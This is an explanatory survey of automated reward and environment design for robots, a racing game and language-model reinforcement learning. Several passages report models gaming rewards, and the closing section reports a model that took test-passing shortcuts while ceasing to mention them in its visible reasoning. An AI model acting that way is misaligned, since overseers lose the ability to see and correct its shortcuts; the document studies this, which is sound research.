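All the methods compared so far start from an existing environment in which an ordinary learning algorithm can learn. A designer with a new robot or game has no such environment yet, so someone must build one before the search for a reward can begin.

The search needs a task score, and Ma and colleagues took the one for Eureka from the benchmarks. For a new task, a designer has to write a score or leave the judging to a vision-language model, which isn't always reliable. Even then, someone has to write down what the model should look for. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model derive the score from a description of the system and its goal, but people still have to write that description.

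The reward code also needs state variables it can read, which on a real robot have to come from sensors or cameras.

The simulator also has to work. In the case study *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, a four-legged robot's training runs kept freezing on rough ground. The AI agent tried several settings without success before it traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. Switching to smoother terrain helped, but the eleventh of 14 batches was the first in which every run finished. The agent did this debugging itself, while a person chose the broad direction. The fix also removed stairs from the robot's training, and whether that is acceptable depends on where the robot will have to walk.

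Finally, someone has to choose the training settings, which Eureka also took from the benchmarks. In a new environment, a program could search for them, as Dierkes and colleagues did, but that requires more training runs.

### The reward is only one part

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers have focused too narrowly on the reward. They use the term "environment shaping" for all the changes that make an environment easier to learn in, and they state the problem like this:

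choose f to maximise J(π*, E_test), where π* is the best policy for the environment f(E_ref)

E_ref is a plain simulation of the situation the robot will face, and f is the full set of changes that the designer makes to it. J is the task score, measured in a separate simulation, E_test, without any of those changes. If f may change only the reward, this is the reward design problem again. But f can also change other parts:

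- **Observations.** The simulator could give the policy every number it stores. For Anymal, a four-legged robot, the designers selected the useful ones, rescaled them and expressed speeds relative to the robot's body.
- **Actions.** The policy could set the force of each motor directly. For AllegroHand, a robot hand that handles an object, it chooses target positions for the joints, and handwritten code smooths these and converts them into forces.
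- **Starting states and goals.** A robot placed at random on rough ground may start with its feet below the surface. Engineers avoid this by letting it walk off a flat patch first.
- **Episode endings.** Humanoid's episode ends when its torso drops below a certain height, so it doesn't spend the remaining time on the floor.

Popular benchmarks include all this work. To measure its effect, Park and colleagues removed one part at a time, trained a new policy each time and tested it in the unshaped environment. Higher scores are better, but scores aren't comparable between robots.

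| What they changed | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Direct motor forces | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| All simulator numbers as observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early endings | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| One starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| One goal | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

AllegroHand's score fell to 0 with a sparse reward. It also fell to 0 when episodes continued after the hand had dropped the object, presumably because the hand was then empty for most of training. For Humanoid, the sparse reward lowered the score by less than a third, while using either raw observations or direct motor forces made the policy fail almost completely. Automating only the reward would therefore leave a designer with most of the work on Humanoid.

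Not all of the shaping helped. With a single goal, AllegroHand scored nearly four times as high, perhaps because it trained on exactly what the test required. Park and colleagues write that ending episodes early improved training on all three robots, but their figures for Anymal show no benefit. The paper reports one number per setting without an error range, so small differences in the table mean little.

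### Why one change at a time gets stuck

A designer could try to automate the parts in turn, starting with the observations, then moving on to the actions and the reward. This can fail because a change to one part may help only in combination with a change to another. Suppose a walking robot gets these success rates:

| | Raw observations | Shaped observations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 20% | 15% |
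| Shaped reward | 10% | 90% |

A search starts with raw observations and a sparse reward, which give a success rate of 20%. Changing only the reward lowers the rate to 10%. For example, a penalty for walking at the wrong speed may teach the robot to stand still if its policy can't work out its speed from the raw observations. Changing only the observations lowers the rate to 15%. The search rejects both changes and never tries them together, which would raise the rate to 90%.

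Park and colleagues tested this with a search that was given the handmade version of every part and only had to select which ones to use. On each of three robots, they found several combinations that no single change could improve but that weren't the best available. These combinations differed from one another in two to four parts. Dierkes and colleagues had found a similar problem in LunarLander, where a better result could require changing a reward weight and a hyperparameter together.

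### Giving Eureka more to design

Observations and actions are also defined in code, so Park and colleagues had Eureka write them. They tested this on the Anymal robot, using the latest GPT-4 model at the time and five rounds of 16 candidates. The score measures how closely the robot follows commands, with 1 being perfect. The handmade environment scored 0.973.

| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
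| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward, observations and actions | no working code |

Eureka matched the human designers on each part when people had already designed the others. When it had to design two parts together, its score fell sharply. The test covers only one robot, and Eureka had no more attempts for two parts than for one, although there were far more combinations to try. The test is also weak evidence about current language models, which rarely fail to produce working code for a task like this.

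### Joint searches since then

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, a method that searches for observations and rewards together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes pairs of programs, one for the observations and one for the reward. LIMEN trains three policies with each pair and scores the pair by their average success rate. It keeps good pairs with different numbers of observations and levels of reward-code complexity, and the language model improves on them. Each search tries 30 pairs.

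LIMEN was tested on three gridworld tasks and two robot tasks, and training was then repeated ten times with the best pair of observations and reward for each task. Success rates were 99%, 99% and 85% on the gridworlds, 48% for a four-legged robot recovering from pushes, and 45% for an arm following a moving target. A search over rewards alone reached only 19% on the second gridworld and 1% on the third. The standard observations there show a small patch of the grid around the agent, and no reward the search found could make up for that limited view. On the arm task, a search over observations alone reached 0% because the sparse reward was too hard to learn from.

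Searching for both the reward and the observations isn't always better. On the arm, changing only the reward gave 70%, while the joint search gave 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the observations had become too complicated. The best pair had also scored 67% during the search, before it was retrained, but the highest of 30 averages, each from only three runs, tends to be a lucky one.

Results also vary from search to search. Jaswal and colleagues ran five searches on the hardest gridworld. Two found pairs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three never got above 10%. The 85% comes from retraining the best result of the five.

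When the language model wrote 30 pairs of programs independently, without seeing any results, even the best fell far short of LIMEN's on all four tasks tested. In the Eureka experiment in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by contrast, a large number of independent rewards did about as well as several rounds with feedback. Feedback may matter more when two programs have to fit together.

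With LIMEN, people still choose the actions, starting states, episode endings and PPO settings, and must also supply a success measure and a description of the simulator's variables. *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives more of this work to a language model, which redesigns the observations, actions and reward, then chooses the learning algorithm, neural network and hyperparameters. On standard walking robots, the resulting setups beat the default in almost every case. For example, Ant's score with PPO rose from 2,811 to 3,832. But the method started from environments that already worked.

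*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the most. Its AI agents build the whole task from a written request, including the scene, starting states, end conditions, observations, actions and reward. They work in stages, and a program checks each stage before the next begins. For instance, it sends random actions to the robot to see whether the arm moves where it should. These checks catch many mistakes before they can spoil the reward search.

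On four tasks in the simulator IsaacLab, such as stacking three cubes, the resulting policies succeeded 88.5% to 100% of the time. In another simulator, MJLab, they succeeded 22% of the time or less on three of the four tasks, although the agents wrote similar rewards across simulators. The main reason was that the agents couldn't find physics settings that kept the robot stable.

Besides the request, people gave HARBOR the robot models, the table layout, the definition of success, and templates and advice from earlier projects. On a simple cube-pushing task, the reward stage succeeded in nine of ten attempts with this material and in two of ten without it. Eureka and REvolve, using the same language model and a finished environment, scored 0% on stacking cubes. Li and colleagues attribute HARBOR's success at stacking to advice that the other two methods didn't have, which helped it build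 a reward in stages.

These results show that language models can design several parts of an environment together, though the 2024 test might suggest otherwise. None of them repeats the Anymal experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from better searches. Park and colleagues' main argument holds up well. LIMEN's 1% with rewards alone is the kind of failure they predicted, and HARBOR needs much more than a reward writer.

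### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot because the floor is more slippery or the motors are weaker than in the simulator. Engineers often prepare the policy for these differences by randomly varying quantities such as friction and motor strength during training, which they call domain randomisation. Someone has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy may still fail on the real floor, and if they are too wide, it may never learn to walk.

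Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, automated this choice along with the reward:

1. Eureka searches for a reward, with an added instruction to make the robot move safely and smoothly.
2. A program changes one physical quantity at a time, such as friction, and records the range in which the trained policy still works.
3. GPT-4 uses these ranges to write 16 randomisation plans, and the program trains new policies under each.

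They tested the policies on a Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade | handmade | 1.32 |
| Plain Eureka | none | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | none | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | handmade | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average of 16 plans | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, best plan | 1.83 |

Plain Eureka's policy didn't walk at all, but the reward written with the safety instruction made the robot walk at 1.21 metres per second even without randomisation. Adding that instruction to the prompt therefore seems to have helped a lot. The measured ranges were also essential. When GPT-4 had to choose randomisation ranges without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous. The comparison with the handmade setup slightly favours DrEureka, because the handmade policy had learned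 to walk at a range of speeds.

The researchers also used DrEureka to train the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward or randomisation plan. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for about 15 seconds on average, with a support to catch it if it fell.

This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' result. DrEureka designs the reward first and the randomisation afterwards, because its developers considered a joint search too demanding. It uses observations, actions and training settings that people designed. The researchers also had to try all 16 plans on the real robot, because they had no reliable way to pick the best one in simulation.

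### Counting the training runs

The number of policy-training runs per task varies a lot between methods:

| Method | Runs per task |
|---|---|
| Eureka, full procedure | 5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 rewards = 400 |
| LIMEN | 30 pairs × 3 policies = up to 90 |
| BIRD, full budget | 5 rounds × 8 rewards = 40 |
| Reward Design Agent, humanoid | 5 rounds × 8 rewards = 40 |
| Reward Design Agent, tabletop | 5 rounds × 4 rewards = 20 |

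BIRD's 40 runs cover only the use of a finished recipe. Developing one took about 7,000 runs or more, because the benchmark's researchers tried 24 versions on four tasks, with at least three searches for each version on each task and mostly 24 to 30 runs per search. That effort is worthwhile only if the recipe carries over to many other tasks.

Whether an automated search is cheaper than a human designer depends mainly on the cost of each training run. Suppose a designer would need 10 runs and 20 hours of work, at $80 an hour, to find a good reward by hand. A 40-run search saves $1,600 of the designer's time but needs 30 extra runs, so it saves money if a run costs less than about $53. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour, that is about 27 hours of training. With Eureka's 400 runs, the break-even cost is about $4 per run, or two hours of training. The language model adds little to the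 total, since Jaswal and colleagues paid $3 to $11 per search to use it.

For a policy that trains in an hour, a 40-run search is therefore clearly cheaper, provided the environment and the task score already exist. But Park and colleagues point out that some of the best methods for real robots take weeks to train a single policy. If a run takes three weeks, five rounds of eight runs take 15 weeks, even with enough computers to train all eight at once. A person would wait just as long for each result, but would need only one run per revision instead of eight.

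### A racing game with ten-day runs

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in Gran Turismo 7, a commercial racing game. The benchmark was GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, which drives better than the best human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period. One full training run takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

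To reduce the computation each search needed, the researchers trained a policy under each candidate reward for only a fifth of the usual time. Each search tried five rewards in each of four rounds, and these 20 short runs used about as much training as four full ones. The researchers then trained a policy in full under the winning reward. As with DEHB, short runs can miss a good reward if the policy learns slowly at first.

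GPT-4o wrote the rewards. In place of a task score, the trained drivers were compared in pairs by a vision-language model, which used video and driving data. The model agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, the model agreed with them 63% of the time.

People still had several jobs:

- They described the task in one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".
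- They gave the language model a list of the game's variables, after making sure the names and comments were clear.
- One of the researchers looked at the best driver of each round and wrote comments on it.
- They trained the policies with GT Sophy's algorithm and hyperparameters.

The researchers ran ten searches and raced each final driver from last place against 19 game-controlled opponents. They counted a driver as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They also tried replacing the person's comments with a language model's, and writing only one reward per round.

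| | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Without a person's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best driver finished an average of 243 metres behind the leader, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert. So the system could beat a carefully handmade reward, but a single search had only about a 30% chance of doing so. All the races used one car on one track, so the results don't show whether the rewards would work elsewhere in the game.

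A person's comments made the biggest difference to whether the drivers obeyed the rules. Giving them took little time, since the person reviewed only one driver per round. Without the comments, even a search with five rewards per round mostly produced drivers that hit other cars or left the track too often.

The language model wrote ten rewards per round. To save training runs, a program kept only the five that agreed best with earlier comparisons, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. But this filter became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, and each search collected just ten comparisons per round, so it probably didn't help much.

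The weights also remained a problem. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match a reward that had beaten GT Sophy, the average correlation with it was nearly 1. The language model had evidently found most of the right terms across searches, but not the right weights. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that better weight tuning could make good drivers more consistent, but leave that to future work.

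## Does the same tuning problem arise in training language models?

Training language models by reinforcement learning raises largely the same problem. Developers add rewards for a tidy format, a short answer or sound intermediate steps. The weights on these rewards that work for one model or set of problems often don't suit another.

In the basic setup, a program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model is the policy, and the state is the text so far. Each action is one token, a word or part of a word, and the environment only has to append it to the text. At the end, a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is sparse, since it may arrive after thousands of tokens.

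A new robot policy may never earn such a reward by chance, but a language model has already learned from a great deal of text and usually solves some of the problems. GRPO, a common learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they all get an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from it. With 16 answers, at least one is correct 97% of the time if each has a 20% chance of success, but only 15% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Added rewards can help with such hard problems, and developers also use them to control the format and length of answers.

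### When a longer answer pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.1. A longer answer then pays only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than 10 percentage points per extra 1,000 tokens. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens has to add more than 30 points:

| Problem | Correct with 1,000 tokens | Correct with 4,000 tokens | Expected reward, short | Expected reward, long |
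|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Very hard | 1% | 10% | −0.09 | −0.30 |

On the easy problem, extra reasoning can add at most 5 points, so the short answer scores higher. On the hard one, it adds 50 points, more than the length penalty takes away. On the very hard one, it makes success ten times as likely but adds only 9 points, so the model scores best by giving up immediately. A correct answer of 10,000 tokens would earn 0, the same as writing nothing. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns of this effect, and also reports that its length penalty shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

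Changing the form of the length penalty can help. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the expected reward on the very hard problem rises from 0.009 for the short answer to 0.06 for the long one, so training favors the long answer. Another option, ALP, multiplies the per-token penalty on each problem by the share of answers that are currently correct, with a minimum of 1/16 for a group of 16 answers. On the very hard problem, 3,000 extra tokens would then lower the reward by about 0.02 points instead of 0.3.

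Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested several length penalties at different strengths on three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on one set of maths problems and tested them on four separate benchmarks. Accuracy often peaked at a medium length. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the largest model solved 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer with the best setting of ALP, one of the penalties, compared with 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

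But Qwen3-1.7B, another of the three models, did at least as well without a penalty as with the best ALP setting. On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, both these models kept improving as their answers got longer. The best penalty strength therefore depended on the model and the problems, even though ALP adapts to difficulty. Somebody still has to choose its base penalty per token, and Nohara and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work.

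Testing different penalties takes a lot of compute. In each of their experiments, the slowest training run took at least 576 GPU hours, more than Dierkes and colleagues needed for a whole search on Humanoid. At 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, the penalty in the example above, one ALP run became unstable and failed, but a second run with the same settings worked.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the weight on length harder to interpret. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and their advantages are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 0.001, their rewards are 0.999 and 0.998, and their advantages are still 1 and −1. Lowering the penalty therefore weakens the pressure to be brief only on problems where some answers are wrong.

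Other experiments also found that weights don't always have the expected effect. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), answers became too long whether the length reward was weighted below or above the accuracy reward. The paper attributes this to the rewards' different scales, which let accuracy dominate training even when its weight was smaller. The exact weight can matter less, though. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tried a range of penalties on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Very strong penalties suppressed useful reasoning, but weakening the penalty below 0.33 mostly made answers longer, with little effect on accuracy.

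*DLER* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to poor optimisation rather than to the penalty. With better training settings, the simplest penalty, which cuts answers off at a fixed limit, shortened answers by over 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. This fits the finding from simulated robots that the best weight depends on the hyperparameters. A limit is easier to interpret than the per-token penalty it replaces, but researchers still have to choose it.

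### Paying for the right format

A checker has to find the final answer before it can check it, so developers often give the model a bonus for putting the answer in the right place. This bonus is much easier to get than the reward for being correct.

*FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting frames to look at. When the format bonus was about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model soon stopped requesting frames and guessed instead, because each request risked a formatting error that would lose the bonus.

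Suppose a guess is correct 25% of the time and never breaks the format. Looking at frames avoids errors 70% of the time, and the answer is then correct 60% of the time. A formatting error forfeits everything. With b as the bonus and 1 point for a correct answer:

guessing: b + 0.25

looking: 0.7 × (b + 0.6)

If the format bonus b is 1, guessing earns 1.25 and looking earns 1.12, but if b is 0.1, guessing earns 0.35 and looking earns 0.49. Looking earns more when b is below about 0.57. On harder questions, where a guess is correct 10% of the time and an answer after looking 30%, that threshold falls to about 0.37. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion more generally, that a format bonus encourages reward hacking on problems where correct answers are rare and the format is easy. *FrameThinker* dropped the bonus because an invalid request already ended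 the attempt and lost the reward for a correct answer.

Advice conflicts on how to award such bonuses. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, recommends giving them only when the answer is correct. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simply adding a format bonus often worked best and that more complicated conditions could reduce accuracy. Training collapsed early under one of its rules, which allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer to stop the model from rambling.

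Limiting a bonus to successful responses doesn't prevent every problem either. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) combined a program that checks whether a response follows instructions with a bonus for text to which the original model assigned high probability. The bonus was meant to preserve quality, and only responses that had earned some reward from the checker could get it. The model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

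Small pilot experiments may not help much in choosing between rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared a reward for exact matches with the correct answer, one that also gave partial credit for overlapping words, and one that added a format reward to the partial credit. A pilot with a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted that the version with the format reward would do worst. In the main experiment, that version did best in two of three training runs, and partial credit alone did best in the third. Exact matching came last in all three, which would happen about 4% of the time if the choice of reward made no difference.

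Model size also affected the results in *MCP Bridge* (2025), which trained two models to call software tools. For the 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding only a well-formed call worked nearly as well as also rewarding the choice of tool. Rewarding only the choice of tool hurt performance in some subject areas, notably finance for smaller models.

### Credit for intermediate steps

A model can get nine steps of a calculation right and the tenth wrong, and the checker gives it no reward. A process reward gives credit for each step, usually with a second model as the judge. As with robots, judging steps is harder than judging results. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies using only such judges' scores as the reward. The scores became almost perfect while accuracy stagnated, and 43% of the gain in score came from changes in style.

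Developers therefore usually combine step scores with the reward for a correct answer, which means choosing another weight. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared several mixtures and found the best balance with:

reward = 0.2 × correct answer + 0.8 × correct steps

Checking the steps improved success by 4 to 5% on problems that went beyond the training material. A stricter rule, which rewarded a correct answer only if the steps were correct too, also helped.

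The same weights would be risky with a judge that gives wrong solutions high scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits this risk by comparing step scores only among answers with the same outcome. If two wrong answers have step scores of 0.9 and 0.7, they get +0.1 and −0.1, so wrong answers as a group gain nothing from steps that look good. Without this correction, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 74.92% to 67.78%.

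*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, on three model sizes and two datasets, and none worked. Even scores that seemed plausible were specific to one type of task. A score for linear algebra, for example, looked very different from one for logical inference. Robot designers have a similar problem when they write new shaping terms for each task.

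A language model can also work out the credit for each step after seeing how an attempt ended. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), one model reads the attempt and writes advice about each action. The program then measures how much this advice changes the policy's choice:

credit for an action ∝ log(probability with the advice / probability without it)

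If the advice raises the probability of turning right from 20% to 60%, turning right gets a credit of log 3, or about 1.1, before scaling. In a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, this method estimated the value of actions accurately with about a hundredth as many attempts as averaging over returns needed. No one had to write a reward for picking up the key. But the experiments covered only this corridor and four small grid tasks with a short list of possible actions, whereas a language model solving a maths problem chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step.

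### Searching for a maths reward

The search methods developed for robots also work on language models, at least on a small scale. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used a loop much like Eureka's to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

1. Kimi K2, a larger language model, writes ten reward functions in Python.
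2. A program trains the small model for 500 steps under each one, always together with three fixed rewards for format and correct answers.
3. It ranks the rewards by the trained models' scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions.
4. Kimi K2 receives the ranking and writes ten more.

Five rounds produced 50 rewards and took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then combined five of the rewards, one from each round, and accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 43.8% for the three fixed rewards alone. The reported rise in F1 from 0.609 to 0.795 adds no information, because their F1 is calculated from accuracy alone, as 2a/(1 + a).

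The best single reward did almost as well, with 64.9%. It gives 3 points if the reasoning has at least three lines, whatever they contain. A model could easily exploit this by padding its reasoning, so the researchers compared correct and wrong answers. The correct ones had more lines (6.5 against 5.5 on average), and more of those lines contained arithmetic, so the model apparently wasn't just adding empty lines.

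Better formatting accounts for part of the gain. The strict test marks an answer wrong if it isn't between the right tags. When the researchers accepted a number anywhere in the text, accuracy with the top three rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, slightly above the 67.3% for the best set of five. They don't give the looser figure for the fixed rewards alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 22-point improvement came from better maths.

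The search also had no held-out test. The small model didn't train on the test questions, but the program used them to choose the rewards, and the final results come from the same questions. Picking the best of 50 noisy results might add a few points, but not 22. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't test whether the rewards would help with other maths problems or another model, which is a larger uncertainty. The code would need rewriting for a different answer format.

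On average, the searched rewards helped little. Their average F1 was 0.596 in the first round, slightly below the result without any searched reward, and 0.632 in the last. Three rewards ruined training. One gave 3 points for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and subtracted 1 point otherwise, so the model shortened its reasoning, and accuracy fell to 9%. Another subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to discourage copying, and the model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guess.

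As a control, the researchers combined five randomly chosen rewards, and accuracy fell to 2%. They take this as evidence that ranking and feedback produced the gain. However, the five included the worst of all 50 rewards, which had an accuracy of 3% when used alone. The control shows that removing disastrous rewards is important, but not that feedback between rounds helps to write better ones.

When no program can check an answer, a language model can grade it against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. Models can write these rubrics too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method called ARCO that develops rubrics and rewards together for the individual steps of an agent's task. The survey's summary describes ARCO's design but gives no results on held-out tasks. Testing on held-out tasks matters because a rubric can suit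 one kind of problem and fail on another, just as a reward weight can. For example, "States the formula used" is a sensible criterion for physics but not for history.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Robotics and language model training use the same outer loop to tune reward weights, and the weights fail to carry over for a similar reason: the best trade-off depends on what the policy can already do. But robot designers usually have to retune for a new body or environment. A language model's environment only appends tokens, so its designers have to retune when the model or the mix of problems changes.

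The added terms also have a different purpose. A distance term in a robot's reward should help the robot learn without changing the goal, and potential-based shaping can guarantee that the goal stays the same. A length penalty is meant to change which answer is best, so that guarantee would defeat its purpose.

The most important difference is that a language model writes the text its grader reads. It can make its reasoning look more careful without reasoning more carefully, or stop mentioning something it still does. A simulator calculates the distance between sponge and dirt from their positions, so the robot can reduce it only by moving one of them. Robots can exploit a camera's blind spots in a similar way, but a designer working in a simulator can usually use the exact positions instead, and there is no equivalent variable for whether an argument is sound.

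### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

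During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who measured only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, then unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training.

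Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt succeeds half the time, earning 0.5 on average, while a shortcut always earns 1. A penalty of 0.6 for mentioning the shortcut lowers its reward to 0.4, less than an honest attempt earns on average. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention still earns 1 however large the penalty is, so no choice of weight can fix this term. The penalty would have to depend on the shortcut itself, which is harder to detect than a mention of it.

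In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence about the increase in shortcuts, which may have had other causes.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.
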